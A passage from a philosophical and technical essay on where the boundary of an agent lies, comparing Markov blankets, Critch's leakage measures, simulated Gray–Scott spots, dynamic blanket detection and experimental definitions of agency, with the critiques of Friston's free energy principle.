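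Allowing such maps creates a different problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. They also matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence receives something. The untrained models responded to interventions as the algorithm predicted 100 per cent of the time. If a search for agents allowed every possible map, it could presumably find an agent in noise.

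Restricting the maps to linear ones removes the problem for neural networks, although there is evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps could achieve a perfect match as training progressed, so a map's complexity is informative even when its accuracy isn't. Similarly, a moving boundary is more convincing if a short rule identifies it in every state than if each state needs a separate instruction.

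### New matter, division and merging

A fixed blanket can also stop fitting an agent that stays in place. By one estimate, the slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its entire cell membrane every 4 to 10 minutes. A blanket made of particular molecules would soon be scattered through the cell and its surroundings. Friston has contrasted the cell with a candle flame, which he said can't have a Markov blanket because its particles are in constant flux. The membrane's particles are in flux too, so this reasoning would also exclude the cell.

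*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* argues that a flame can have a blanket if the blanket is allowed to move. When a flame burns along a fuse, its boundary is the point between the burnt and unburnt parts where the temperature is just high enough for ignition, and this point constantly moves through new material. Tying blankets to fixed material would exclude the flame, yet count any arbitrary piece of the fuse as a thing. Letting them move includes the flame but counts even more arbitrary things, since there are vastly more possible moving blankets. The paper therefore proposes choosing the blankets that give the simplest account of the whole system, and describes an algorithm for tracking them.

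The paper labels each small part of the world as inside, boundary or outside, and the labels can change over time. But a part can't go from inside to outside in a single step. A rule that forbids such jumps in both directions would also suit Critch's definition. If a food molecule moves from outside a cell into its membrane and then inside, any information it carries enters through the boundary, provided the time steps are short enough that the molecule is in the membrane for at least one of them.

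Division is harder, because "the walker" no longer refers to exactly one thing. On a line of three places, where each place has a lamp and may hold a three-bit walker, there are 5,832 possible states. Our partition into V, A, P and E covers only the 192 states that contain exactly one walker. If walkers can divide or die, we need variables for the other states too. The flame paper's model gives each object its own numbered set of variables, so a dividing cell would need an unused set for its second daughter. We would also have to decide which daughter keeps the mother's number.

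Leakage can rule out some ways of following a lineage. If we always follow the leftmost walker and two walkers pass each other, the contents of V and A now come from the other walker, and infiltration rises to as much as two bits. But infiltration is zero if we follow one daughter consistently or treat both daughters as a single agent with two bodies. Critch mentions functional decision theory, in which an agent treats anything running its decision procedure as itself. For exact copies, this would favour treating both daughters as one agent. But he notes that this only moves the problem from physical space to the space of algorithms, where someone still has to say what counts as an input or an output.

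When two cells merge, whether the boundary holds again depends on what we were following. If we were following one cell, its boundary fails because the other cell's contents enter without passing through its sensors, but if we treated the two as one system from the start, nothing has crossed the boundary. Critch's own example is a pair of paramecia that open up to exchange DNA, and each one's boundary leaks while they are joined.

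## Looking for boundaries in simulated worlds

The cells and walkers in the examples so far have only a few bits each, and we chose their rules. A large simulation is a harder test because its objects form by themselves and nobody has decided where they end. It is still easier to study than a living cell, since a researcher can record its complete state and rerun it.

### Chemical spots that divide

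The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals that spread through a flat layer and react. One of them, u, is a kind of food with a constant supply. The other, v, turns u into more v and gradually disappears. At every point,

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=D_u\nabla^2u-uv^2+F(1-u),\qquad \frac{\partial v}{\partial t}=D_v\nabla^2v+uv^2-(F+k)v.$$

The ∇² terms describe diffusion, uv² is the rate of the reaction, and F and k set how quickly u arrives and v disappears. For some values of F and k, v gathers into round spots that grow, stretch and split in two, although no term in the equations represents a spot. When the layer is crowded, the spots compete for u and some of them die.

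Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, used this model to test whether something that looks like an organism has the kind of blanket that Friston's theory requires. The simulated layer was a square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A program marked off the spots in four steps:

1. It chose a cutoff for v that separates spots from background.
2. It marked the peaks of v within the spots, at least 24 pixels apart.
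3. It turned v upside down, so that each peak became the bottom of a bowl, filled all the bowls at the same rate, and drew a line wherever the water from two bowls met.
4. It merged touching regions that overlapped too much to be separate spots.

A typical spot had a radius of about 21 pixels. Pearson represented the inside of a spot by the average v in its core, the outside by the average v in a ring 24 pixels wide just beyond its edge, and the boundary by the flux, the net amounts of u and v diffusing across the edge. One long run provided 96,315 observations of spots from 500 snapshots.

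In every observation, u flowed in and v flowed out. This resembles a division into perceptions and actions, but Pearson points out that it follows almost automatically because the program identifies spots as regions with a lot of v and little u.

### A boundary variable that makes things worse

The inside and outside of a spot shared 0.075 nats of information. Conditioning on a good blanket would reduce this to almost zero, but conditioning on the flux raised it to 0.130 nats, an increase of 73 per cent. The dependence rose in all 20 of the random subsamples that Pearson tried. A test that detects only linear relationships would have been misleading, because by that test the flux removed about 38 per cent of the variance that the inside and outside shared.

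Conditioning on the flux strengthens the dependence between inside and outside because the flux is a collider. It depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides of a spot's edge, so if we know the flux and learn that the inside has more v than usual, the outside probably does too. Pearson checked this explanation by conditioning on the concentrations of u and v at the edge instead, and the dependence fell to 0.061 nats, about a fifth below its original value.

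Pearson then thickened the boundary to include the average concentrations in a band around the spot as well as the flux, and measured the outside in the 24-pixel ring beyond the band. For comparison, Pearson repeated the test on disks of the same size placed where there was no spot.

| Dependence in nats, by width of band | No band | 8 pixels | 16 pixels | 24 pixels | 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
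| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Empty disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

The first value for spots is higher than 0.130 because this test measured the outside slightly differently. The values below zero are estimation errors.

A band about as thick as the spot's radius therefore separates the inside of the spot from what lies beyond the band. An empty disk needs an even thinner band, so Pearson concludes that this separation is a property of the chemical field, in which influence spreads only over short distances. The dependence around a spot reaches about 8 pixels further than around an empty disk, and only this part of the result is specific to spots.

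Critch's measures would have the same difficulty. Suppose we compute the chemistry on a grid where each pixel responds only to itself and its four nearest neighbours at each step. We can draw a ring two pixels thick around any region, and call its outer layer P and its inner layer A. If we record the ring in full, infiltration and exfiltration are both exactly zero, because nothing can cross two pixels in one step. This holds for a patch of background as well as for a spot, so low leakage alone would not distinguish the spots from the background.

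### How far the spot test reaches

Pearson's measures of the inside and outside are single averages. That lack of detail can't explain the dependence between the two sides, because more detailed descriptions of them would share at least as much information given the same flux. More detail about the boundary could reduce the dependence, however, so a complete record of the concentrations along the edge might separate the two sides better than a pair of averages does.

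The test also covers only one instant, while the more recent versions of Friston's theory define blankets over histories. A spot's edge might pass a test over histories, as P did in our chain with no direct link. The Gray–Scott equations contain no noise, whereas Friston's construction assumes it.

Dependence could also arise because the program draws some of its dividing lines according to where a spot's neighbours are. Pearson therefore repeated the test with spots marked off by a fixed cutoff. Conditioning on the flux again raised the dependence, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. All of these results come from one model with one setting of F and k.

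Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots, treating the flux as what a spot senses and the concentration outside as what it has beliefs about. Averaged over 689 divisions, this free energy rose as a spot approached division and fell when it divided. A much simpler quantity, the difference between a spot's profile and an average spot's, followed almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93. We can calculate the free energy the same way whether or not a spot makes inferences, so a plausible curve isn't evidence that it does.

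### Grading a blanket

A single score for how well a boundary works would make it easier to compare different boundaries. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, proposes

$$\rho = 1-\frac{I(V;E\mid B)}{I(V;E)},$$

where B is the boundary. The score is 1 if the boundary removes all the dependence between inside and outside, and 0 if it removes none. Possati gives every point in space its own score by treating everything within a small radius of the point as inside, everything beyond a larger radius as outside, and the shell between them as the boundary. The user chooses both radii.

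On Pearson's figures, the concentration at a spot's edge scores about 0.19 and the flux scores about −0.73. Possati acknowledges that the ratio can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and the algorithm moves any such score to just inside it. A boundary variable that creates dependence therefore looks the same as one that has no effect on it.

Estimating the score from data is also a problem. In one of Possati's examples, the outside affects the boundary and the boundary affects the inside, each with its own random noise. The true dependence between inside and outside given the boundary is zero, but the estimate from 300 samples is 1.44 nats. Possati's most elaborate simulations use a formula to set the density at each point, so they don't show how well the method would work on measured data.

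Estimates of dependence can also be too low. When Pearson added seven columns of random numbers to the flux, the estimate fell from 0.134 to 0.046 nats, although random numbers can't separate inside from outside. Adding more and more variables to a boundary could therefore make it look like a blanket when it isn't one. Pearson also checked for false alarms by running the test on artificial data in which inside and outside were independent given the boundary. The test wrongly indicated a dependence in about 6 per cent of these runs, close to the 5 per cent it allows.

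### Searching without labels

Pearson's program started with a description of what a spot looks like. If we only have a table of unlabelled measurements, we also have to find out which variables belong together. We can't check every possibility, because there are more than a trillion ways to assign just 20 variables to V, A, P and E. A cheaper search goes like this:

1. Discard the variables that hardly ever change.
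2. Sort the rest into groups, so that variables with a lot of mutual information are in the same group.
3. Test whether each group has a blanket, allowing a small amount of leakage.
4. If a group fails, start again with fewer groups.
5. Divide the variables in each successful group into inside, active and passive, and treat everything else as its environment.

This search goes wrong even with simple simulated machines, partly because it tends to merge machines that interact. Suppose two machines each have a sensor, a memory and a motor. The first machine's memory normally copies its sensor, but one time in ten it copies the second machine's motor instead. If the sensor and the motor are independent coin tosses, about 0.05 bits leak into the first machine at each step, as in the leaky cell. The search can accept two machines if the tolerance is 0.1 bits, but at 0.01 bits the first machine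 fails, and the search tries fewer groups until it merges the two. Merging them always removes this leak, because the information then stays inside a single group.

Grouping by mutual information also merges machines that do the same thing. Two solar panels on one roof might each have a sensor that shows whether the sun is out and a memory that holds the sensor's previous reading. If the weather changes at one step in ten, each sensor shares about 0.53 bits with its own memory but a full bit with the other panel's sensor, so the panels are grouped together. The blanket test accepts the pair, but it would also accept each panel separately because each memory depends only on its own sensor, so leakage gives no reason to prefer either grouping.

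Rare events are another difficulty. A smoke alarm that stays silent throughout the recording has no mutual information with anything, so the search discards it. Even a variable that changes once or twice provides too little data to identify its role.

### Labels that change over time

A group of fixed variables also can't follow the walker. The algorithm in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* avoids this with its changing labels. It assumes that a small set of hidden numbers drives everything we can measure. Some of these describe the environment (s), some the boundary (b) and some the inside of the object (z). From one step to the next, they change according to

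$$\begin{pmatrix}s'\\b'\\z'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}A_{ss}&A_{sb}&0\\A_{bs}&A_{bb}&A_{bz}\\0&A_{zb}&A_{zz}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}s\\b\\z\end{pmatrix}+\text{constant}+\text{noise}.$$

The two zeros prevent the environment and the inside from affecting each other directly. The boundary has no separate active and passive parts. Each measured part of the world has a label that determines whether s, b or z drives its measurements at that moment.

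The algorithm fits the model by alternately estimating the hidden numbers that best match the current labels and the labels that best match those hidden numbers. It also adjusts the rules of motion as it goes. Because the result can depend on the starting point, each fit was repeated at least ten times, and the version with the best score was kept. The score rewards a close match to the data and penalises unnecessary complexity.

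The simplest test was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings into one end sends a ball out from the other. An older method with fixed labels always found a single object centred on the middle ball, however the balls were moving. The new algorithm most often labelled whichever balls were swinging as the object and the still ones as the environment, with no ball in the boundary except briefly around a collision. Its second most common answer labelled the still balls as the boundary, a ball swinging on one side as the object, and a ball swinging on the other side as the environment. People might describe the toy in either way.

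The algorithm was also run on 200 simulated flames burning along fuses. It usually labelled the burning zone as the object, the zone's front and back edges as the boundary, and the burnt and unburnt fuse as the environment. When a flame went out, the object label disappeared. Some lower-scoring fits instead labelled the burnt fuse as the object and the burning zone as its boundary. Even in the preferred fits, the hidden numbers for the object mostly tracked the heat released, while the hidden numbers for the environment tracked the flame's position.

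The next test used the Lorenz system, which contains no separate objects. It is a set of equations for a single moving point that loops around one centre for a while and then switches to another. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. The paper suggests interpreting this as a change of phase. That is a useful description of the motion, but the result also means that an "object" label doesn't establish that there is an object. The algorithm assumes that the hidden numbers have a blanket and doesn't test whether the measurements support this.

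In the last test, a simulated soup of particles formed something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane that later grew rotating arms. The model allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: the original disorder, the simple membrane, the membrane with arms, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. This separated the membrane from the nucleus, but it also treated the membrane as a new object when its shape changed. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept switching between objects.

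In these tests, success mainly means that the labels look sensible to a person. The paper also warns against using the current version for prediction. That version's rules of motion are linear, so it treats any nonlinear behaviour as noise, and without new data it soon fails to keep each part correctly labelled.

### Finding agents by experiment

All of these methods rely only on observation. An experimenter could tell the two solar panels apart by covering one of them, because only that panel's memory would change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes using experiments of this kind to define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. Nor is a solar panel that always responds to sunlight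 in the same way.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips the opposite way three quarters of the time, this probability falls to 0.3, so a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left.

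Kenton and colleagues model the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese as three variables. Each variable also has a mechanism, which is the rule that determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of the position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule. The procedure has three steps:

1. For every pair of variables or mechanisms, hold everything else fixed, change one and see whether the other responds.
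2. When one mechanism responds to another, repeat the experiment with some of the later effects cut off. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. It adapts to where the cheese is for its own sake, but only as long as its choice has an effect.
3. Call a variable a decision if its mechanism adapts in this way, and call the variable that it adapts to for its own sake a utility. Decisions and utilities that these links connect belong to the same agent.

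They prove that the procedure identifies the agents correctly under five assumptions. Among other things, agents must always respond optimally to a change, and the experimenter must be able to give any variable any rule. The agents must also have a chance to learn about each change, which for a real mouse would mean many trials after every adjustment to the ice. They work through examples by reasoning about what the experiments would show, and do not apply the procedure to recorded data.

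The results sometimes put the edge of an agent in an unexpected place. If we replace a heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The thermostat is therefore not an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler. A program trained by trial and error usually stops adapting once training is over, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent, and generally not the finished program. By this reasoning, a bacterium whose responses are completely fixed would be an agent only together with the evolution that produced them.

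Unlike Critch's description error, these experiments show whether a system would act differently if its actions had different consequences. But the procedure can identify a decision without identifying what is inside the system that made it, and it doesn't locate the mouse's skin or measure what information passes through it.

Experiments don't prevent agents from merging either. Kenton and colleagues consider a robot that helps a person and has exactly the same utility as the person, so the procedure attributes both their decisions to one agent. The procedure can also miss an agent that can affect its own utility only by changing how another agent decides.

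### What each method must be told

Each of these methods needs more than a bare description of the world.

| Method | What the user must supply | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a spot's edge | A way to recognise spots, a candidate boundary, and measures of inside and outside | How much dependence the boundary leaves |
| Grouping by mutual information | A list of variables and a tolerance for leakage | Groups of variables, sorted into roles |
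| Blanket density | Two radii | A score for each point in space |
| Changing labels | The parts to label, the largest number of objects, and the form of the rules of motion | Labels over time and rules of motion |
| Experiments on mechanisms | A list of variables, and a way to change each one and its mechanism | Decisions, utilities and the agents they belong to |

Experiments on mechanisms need no tolerance or radius, but their results still depend on which variables the model includes. In one example from Kenton and colleagues, an engineer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. If the model includes all three stages, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. If it leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out the readings, the blueprint is still the decision,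 but the thermometer becomes the utility.

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. Some learning programs have one part that chooses actions and another, called the critic, that estimates how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed model, these are two agents, because the first tries to choose actions the critic rates highly and the critic tries to make its estimates accurate. A coarser model that leaves out the estimates has a single agent, which tries to get as much reward as possible.

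## Is the boundary in the world or in the observer's model?

Under Kenton and colleagues' procedure, a thermometer counts as a decision or a utility depending on which stages of its manufacture the modeller includes. Critics of formal boundaries think that boundaries normally depend on the modeller's choices in this way. In their view, the line between agent and environment is part of someone's description and would fall elsewhere in another. The most detailed version of this criticism concerns active inference.

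### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature uses "Markov blanket" for two things. A Pearl blanket is a Markov blanket as Pearl defined it, within a statistical model, so changing the model can change the blanket even if the world stays the same. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a physical boundary, such as a cell membrane, that keeps an organism distinct from its surroundings.

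Critics complain that writers slide from treating the boundary as part of a model to treating it as part of the world. In a 2018 article, Allen and Friston write that a boundary "can be described as" a Markov blanket, which is a claim about description. A page later, they write that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket", which is a claim about what keeps an organism from dissolving.

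Many writers who take blankets to be physical boundaries rely on a simulation that Friston published in 2013. Particles move through a thick fluid, pushing each other and influencing each other electrochemically, in both cases only at short range. A third of them can't exert any electrochemical influence. The particles settle into a blob, and Friston then finds a blanket in it:

1. Record which particles affect which others electrochemically at the end of the run, and treat the record as a causal graph.
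2. Take the eight most densely connected nodes as the internal states.
3. Use Pearl's rule to find their blanket.
4. Divide the blanket into sensory and active states, and colour the particles to match.

In the picture, the blanket surrounds the internal particles like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, because when forces act only at short range in a dense blob, only neighbouring particles affect each other. They also list choices that Friston doesn't justify. The graph leaves out the mechanical forces, although the simulation includes them. Friston fixes the number of internal states in advance and assumes that the system has reached its steady state when the run stops. Most importantly, the rule returns a blanket only after someone has labelled some nodes "internal", and it would return one for any other choice of nodes.

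### The hammer in the patient's blanket

Bruineberg and colleagues' best example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps the knee with a hammer, neurons in the spine fire, and the leg kicks. A command from the patient's brain can fire the same neurons. If we take the brain's command as the internal state, its blanket, and so the patient's boundary, contains both the spinal neurons and the doctor's hammer, because Pearl's rule includes the other direct causes of the internal state's direct effects.

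Starting from the spinal neurons doesn't help. The blanket then includes the leg's movement and anything else that could move the leg, such as a kick from somebody else. The hammer becomes a sensory state, and Bruineberg and colleagues ask whether spinal neurons really infer the doctor's intentions from it.

One could object that the graph is too coarse, because the hammer actually hits a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. If we add the tendon and the muscle, a part of the patient's own body replaces the hammer in the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues regard this as further evidence for their view, since the blanket moved when the modeller added detail. There is also no obvious place to stop adding detail. They cite the philosopher Michael Anderson's point that there is always a cause closer to the brain than the fingertip or the retina, down to the ions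 at the last gate of a nerve cell.

Critch's measures lead to a slightly different conclusion. Suppose that at each step the hammer strikes or doesn't, and the brain commands a kick or doesn't, like two fair coin tosses. The spinal neurons fire at the next step if either happened. Let the command be V, the neurons A and the hammer part of E, with nothing in P. The neurons fire whenever there is a command, so the hammer makes a difference only in the half of cases without one. Infiltration is therefore half a bit per step. If we add the stretched muscle as P, so that the hammer acts on the muscle and the muscle on the neurons, infiltration falls to zero. Both descriptions are models, and a modeller is free to choose either, but the infiltration in the coarser one shows that it leaves out a channel, which makes it a worse choice.

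### Inference with a model and inference within a model

Bruineberg and colleagues think that the two kinds of blanket belong to two research programmes. One is inference *with* a model, as when a scientist uses brain scanner data to study a mental process that nobody can observe directly. She draws a graph of how the process might produce the data and reasons backwards. She uses a Pearl blanket to identify which variables she can ignore in each calculation, and she doesn't expect to find it in the patient's head. An animal may also use a model of its surroundings in this way.

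In inference *within* a model, a scientist represents the organism and its surroundings in one graph and asks when one part of the graph comes to infer the state of another. Friston's simulated particles are an example. In this approach, the blanket makes the organism a separate thing, and it exists whether or not a scientist uses it.

Defenders therefore face a dilemma. They can keep to Pearl's blanket, which is mathematically sound but doesn't determine where organisms end. Or they can claim that blankets are real boundaries, which requires premises that the mathematics doesn't supply, for example that the world itself has the structure of the model. Any philosophical conclusion would come from those premises. Bruineberg and colleagues object that such premises are substantive assumptions, not that they are false. They also suggest a more modest reading, on which the simulation shows how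 a boundary could emerge in a highly idealised world.

They see the strongest commitment to real blankets in a 2019 article by Ramstead and others, who describe their claims as ontological and write that "we are letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries". The article later describes placing a Markov blanket around *Homo sapiens*, inside larger blankets that extend out into the universe. If the modeller can place blankets at any of these levels, the organism hasn't carved out its own boundary.

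Critch's definition starts from the complete state of the world, so it is about the world itself rather than a model of it. It assumes that the world has a complete state at each moment and that this state changes in steps with definite probabilities. Applying the definition, however, brings back the problem of distinguishing the world from a model. A biologist who measures leakage through a membrane has a list of measured variables, not the complete state of the world. Her result is directly about those variables, and it is evidence about the membrane only if the list leaves out nothing important.

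### The Markov blanket trick

A different objection applies even if blankets are real. *The Markov Blanket Trick* (Raja, Valluri and colleagues, 2021) argues that the free energy principle is just a way to extend Bayesian inference to every domain. The trick is to put a Markov blanket around whatever we want to study and then describe the inside as inferring the outside. The paper adds that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them.

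In 2020, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg worked through the example of an engine with a centrifugal governor. As the engine speeds up, the governor's spinning weights swing outwards and close a valve, which slows the engine down. The equations of active inference fit this system if we call the position of the weights a belief about the engine's speed and the closing of the valve an action. It is unclear what this adds for someone who already knows how the governor works. If the equations fit engines as readily as animals, the fact that they fit a system isn't evidence that it is an agent.

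Ramstead replied that the argument of Raja and colleagues is valid but relies on a false premise, namely that some interesting systems have no blanket. Ramstead claims that nearly all large systems have at least a weak one. As we saw, the mathematics supports only a weaker claim. Even if Ramstead's claim is true, it defends the generality of the free energy principle but makes the blanket less useful for finding agents.

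### A map of every map

Friston (2022) replied to Bruineberg and colleagues in *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors*, which takes up whether Pearl and Friston blankets are different things, whether researchers use blankets in an ontological sense, and whether any blanket is privileged. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, go further and accuse the critics of a fallacy. They present the free energy principle as a theory of inferences about inferences, in which a scientist models something that is itself modelling its environment. They think it is a mistake to accuse such a theory of confusing the map with the territory, because the theory is about maps. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) similarly describes the principle as a map of any possible map, whether a physical system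 holds that map or someone else draws it of the system.

This is a fair answer to the accusation of fallacy, but it amounts to choosing the innocuous side of the dilemma. We can't use a map of every possible map to determine which one puts the cell's edge in the right place. Ramstead and colleagues also connect the principle to maximum entropy, a rule for choosing probabilities that assume as little as possible beyond stated constraints. Someone still has to state those constraints, which is most of the task of defining a boundary.

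Sánchez-Cañizares (2022) argues that Markov blankets needn't be mere tools and that Bruineberg and colleagues underestimate the case for treating them as actual boundaries. On this view, whether blankets are real depends on how physics distinguishes a system from its environment, and drawing that distinction requires a realist metaphysics. Bruineberg and colleagues could agree with almost all of this, since their point was that treating blankets as real boundaries requires further metaphysical assumptions.

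Another commentator replies that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agenthood to give a single boundary, and that needing auxiliary assumptions doesn't make a boundary arbitrary or a mere instrument. I think this is the strongest of the replies, because most good theories need auxiliary assumptions too. We can't predict an orbit from the theory of gravity until we supply the masses and positions of the planets, and nobody concludes that orbits are subjective. But astronomers can check the masses, and we still need to know whether the choice of variables, scale and dividing line can be checked in a similar way.

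### When the line moves, so does the best policy

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, lets us calculate exactly what depends on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose a robot faces a lamp that is equally likely to be red or green. The left button gives a reward of 1 if the lamp is red, the right button gives 1 if it is green, and the middle button always gives 0.7. The robot's camera records colour, but a filter turns the image grey before it reaches the learning program.

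The robot is physically the same whether the filter is counted as part of the agent or part of the environment. If the filter is part of the agent, the agent observes a coloured lamp, and the optimal policy is to press the matching button, for an average reward of 1. If it is part of the environment, the agent observes a grey picture, and the optimal policy is to press the middle button, for an average reward of 0.7.

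*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the optimal policy, its expected reward and the value of each action in each state can all change when we move the boundary. So can the guarantees that standard learning theorems provide. Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and only one possible action, which gives a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The learner therefore receives 0.5 on average, wherever we draw the boundary. It can't tell the situations apart and always predicts 0.5. If we count this inability as part of the environment, the prediction is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. If we count it as part of the agent, the prediction is wrong in both situations, and the theorem subtracts a penalty for the error. It then guarantees only −0.5, although no reward is below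 zero.

If a computer simulates the environment, we can move the boundary further still, so that the environment's state includes the random number generator and nothing in the environment is random. The optimal agent for this boundary knows the result of every coin toss in advance. Jiang shows that such an agent can be useless as a teacher. In Jiang's example, a hidden state at the end of the game determines which of two actions wins. An agent that sees the hidden state always wins, so it has no reason to take the earlier steps that would improve an ordinary player's chances, and the player can't learn them by watching it.

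We can measure the average reward of any fixed policy by running the robot many times, without deciding where the robot ends. Always pressing the middle button, for example, earns 0.7 wherever we draw the boundary. Many learning algorithms also behave identically under every boundary, since they use only the learner's actual predictions and rewards. Jiang reconstructs the analysis of one standard algorithm from assumptions that don't depend on the boundary either. Optimality is relative to a set of inputs, so the disagreement about what is optimal disappears once we say which inputs we mean.

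### Four commitments

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to agency itself in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that we can't check any of the four conditions in a common definition of agency without a prior commitment. The four commitments together make up a reference frame, which is a broader notion of frame than a choice of variables, scale and dividing line.

| Condition for agency | What the frame must settle | The choice for a thermostat |
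|---|---|---|
| It has a boundary | What is inside | The casing alone, or the casing and the heater |
| It is the source of its actions | Which causal variables to include | Whether the model contains its designers |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | Keeping the room at 20 °C, or just closing a switch |
| It adapts | Which changes of behaviour count | Responding to the cold, or changing how it responds |

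For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, whose procedure finds different agents in different models. For goals, they use an old result about inferring rewards from behaviour, which is that a reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour. We can also say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or that a thermostat stuck at 20 °C has the goal of setting 20 °C. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule does.

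Their argument is philosophical. They don't define a frame mathematically or give a proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They call the choice of commitment arbitrary, but this doesn't follow from what they establish, which is that each condition needs some commitment.

The zero reward shows why: it is consistent with any behavior, because an agent that gains nothing from any action has no reason to prefer one to another. The best we can do is to give each action the same probability. For a working thermostat, this means treating each decision to heat or not as a coin toss, which loses about one bit per decision compared with the rule "heat below 19 °C, stop above 21 °C, and leave the switch as it is in between".

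Abel and colleagues know of such remedies, including a preference for simple explanations and Daniel Dennett's proposal to call something an agent when it is useful to do so. They answer that any such principle is another commitment from outside. That is true, but scientists also rely on such commitments whenever they compare two theories. An astronomer who prefers the theory that predicts eclipses is relying on one, and we don't usually call that preference arbitrary.

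### What links one frame to another

Velocity is the standard example of a quantity that depends on a frame. Suppose a passenger walks forward through a train that is travelling at 30 metres per second. Someone seated on the train measures the passenger's speed as 1 metre per second, and someone on the platform measures it as 31. Both are right, and each can work out the other's figure by adding or subtracting 30. They also agree on some quantities, such as how fast two passengers are approaching each other. This dependence on the frame is harmless because a rule links the frames and some quantities are the same in all of them.

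Critch's definition comes with a rule of this kind. We can translate any division into V, A, P and E into any other, because each division describes every state of the world exactly once. Someone who prefers the cell's membrane and someone who prefers a line through the middle of the cell can each calculate how much both boundaries leak, and they will get the same numbers. Leakage is defined relative to a chosen boundary, as velocity is defined relative to the platform, but its value isn't a matter of opinion.

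Infiltration also stays the same if we relabel the values of a component, for example by measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. The Wasserstein distance, one of Critch's two measures of description error, however, depends on the units. The "most likely internal state", which Friston's school uses to interpret the inside of a blanket as holding beliefs, can also change under relabeling. For example, if droplets vary in size, the most likely radius and the most likely volume generally belong to different droplets.

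Critch has claimed that boundaries have a relatively objective meaning because their definition uses only information and causation, not anyone's preferences. The translation rule supports this, but "relatively" is needed because the measures require probabilities, which people can disagree about. In the leaky cell without a working wall, one bit gets in at every step if E is a fair coin toss, but an observer who thinks the coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time will calculate 0.08 bits. More tosses would settle that disagreement, but the starting state of a world that runs only once can't be sampled repeatedly.

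The more serious limit is that translation works in both directions only between complete descriptions, whereas velocities can always be converted either way. We can turn a film with 50 frames per second into one with 25, but we can't then recover the missing frames. Two rough models that keep different variables may have no translation in either direction, and nearly all real disputes about where an agent ends are between rough models.

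### Could leakage or prediction choose the frame?

Physicists don't treat all frames equally, either. To someone on a merry-go-round, a ball rolling freely across the floor seems to curve although nothing is pushing it. Physicists then correct for the rotation or use a frame in which the ball rolls straight. Leakage, meaning influence that reaches the inside without passing through the boundary, could similarly suggest that the boundary is in the wrong place.

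Abel and colleagues borrow a test case from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick. The stick could count as part of the person or not, depending on what the person is doing. Suppose the person uses the stick to feel their way through a dark room. At each step, an independent coin toss determines whether there is an obstacle in front of the stick. The tip registers the obstacle one step later, the hand registers the tip's state one step after that, and the brain registers the hand's state after another step. The arm then copies the brain. We can compare three boundaries in this system.

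| Inside or on the boundary | Perception (P) | Infiltration per step |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, arm and hand | The hand | 0 bits |
| Brain, arm, hand and stick | The tip of the stick | 0 bits |
| Brain, arm and stick, but not the hand | The tip of the stick | 1 bit |

Leakage rules out the last boundary, because the hand is now part of the environment and acts directly on the brain, but it leaves both the skin and the tip of the stick as possible boundaries. The commentator on Bruineberg and colleagues described this situation, in which more than one boundary is acceptable and plenty are not. But leakage alone rules out too little. As we saw, it also permits boundaries around sets of unconnected lamps and around the whole world.

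If we choose the boundary that predicts best, we also need a penalty for size, because prediction alone favours ever larger agents, as the measures of Krakauer and colleagues do. For the next step, the skin and the tip are tied again, because what is inside or on each boundary fully determines the next state of the inside and the arm. For two steps ahead, the tip is better, because the brain's state will then match what the tip registers now, and an observer who looks only as far as the skin doesn't know that. Including the obstacle lets us predict the brain three steps ahead, and extending the boundary further into the room lets us predict it further ahead still.

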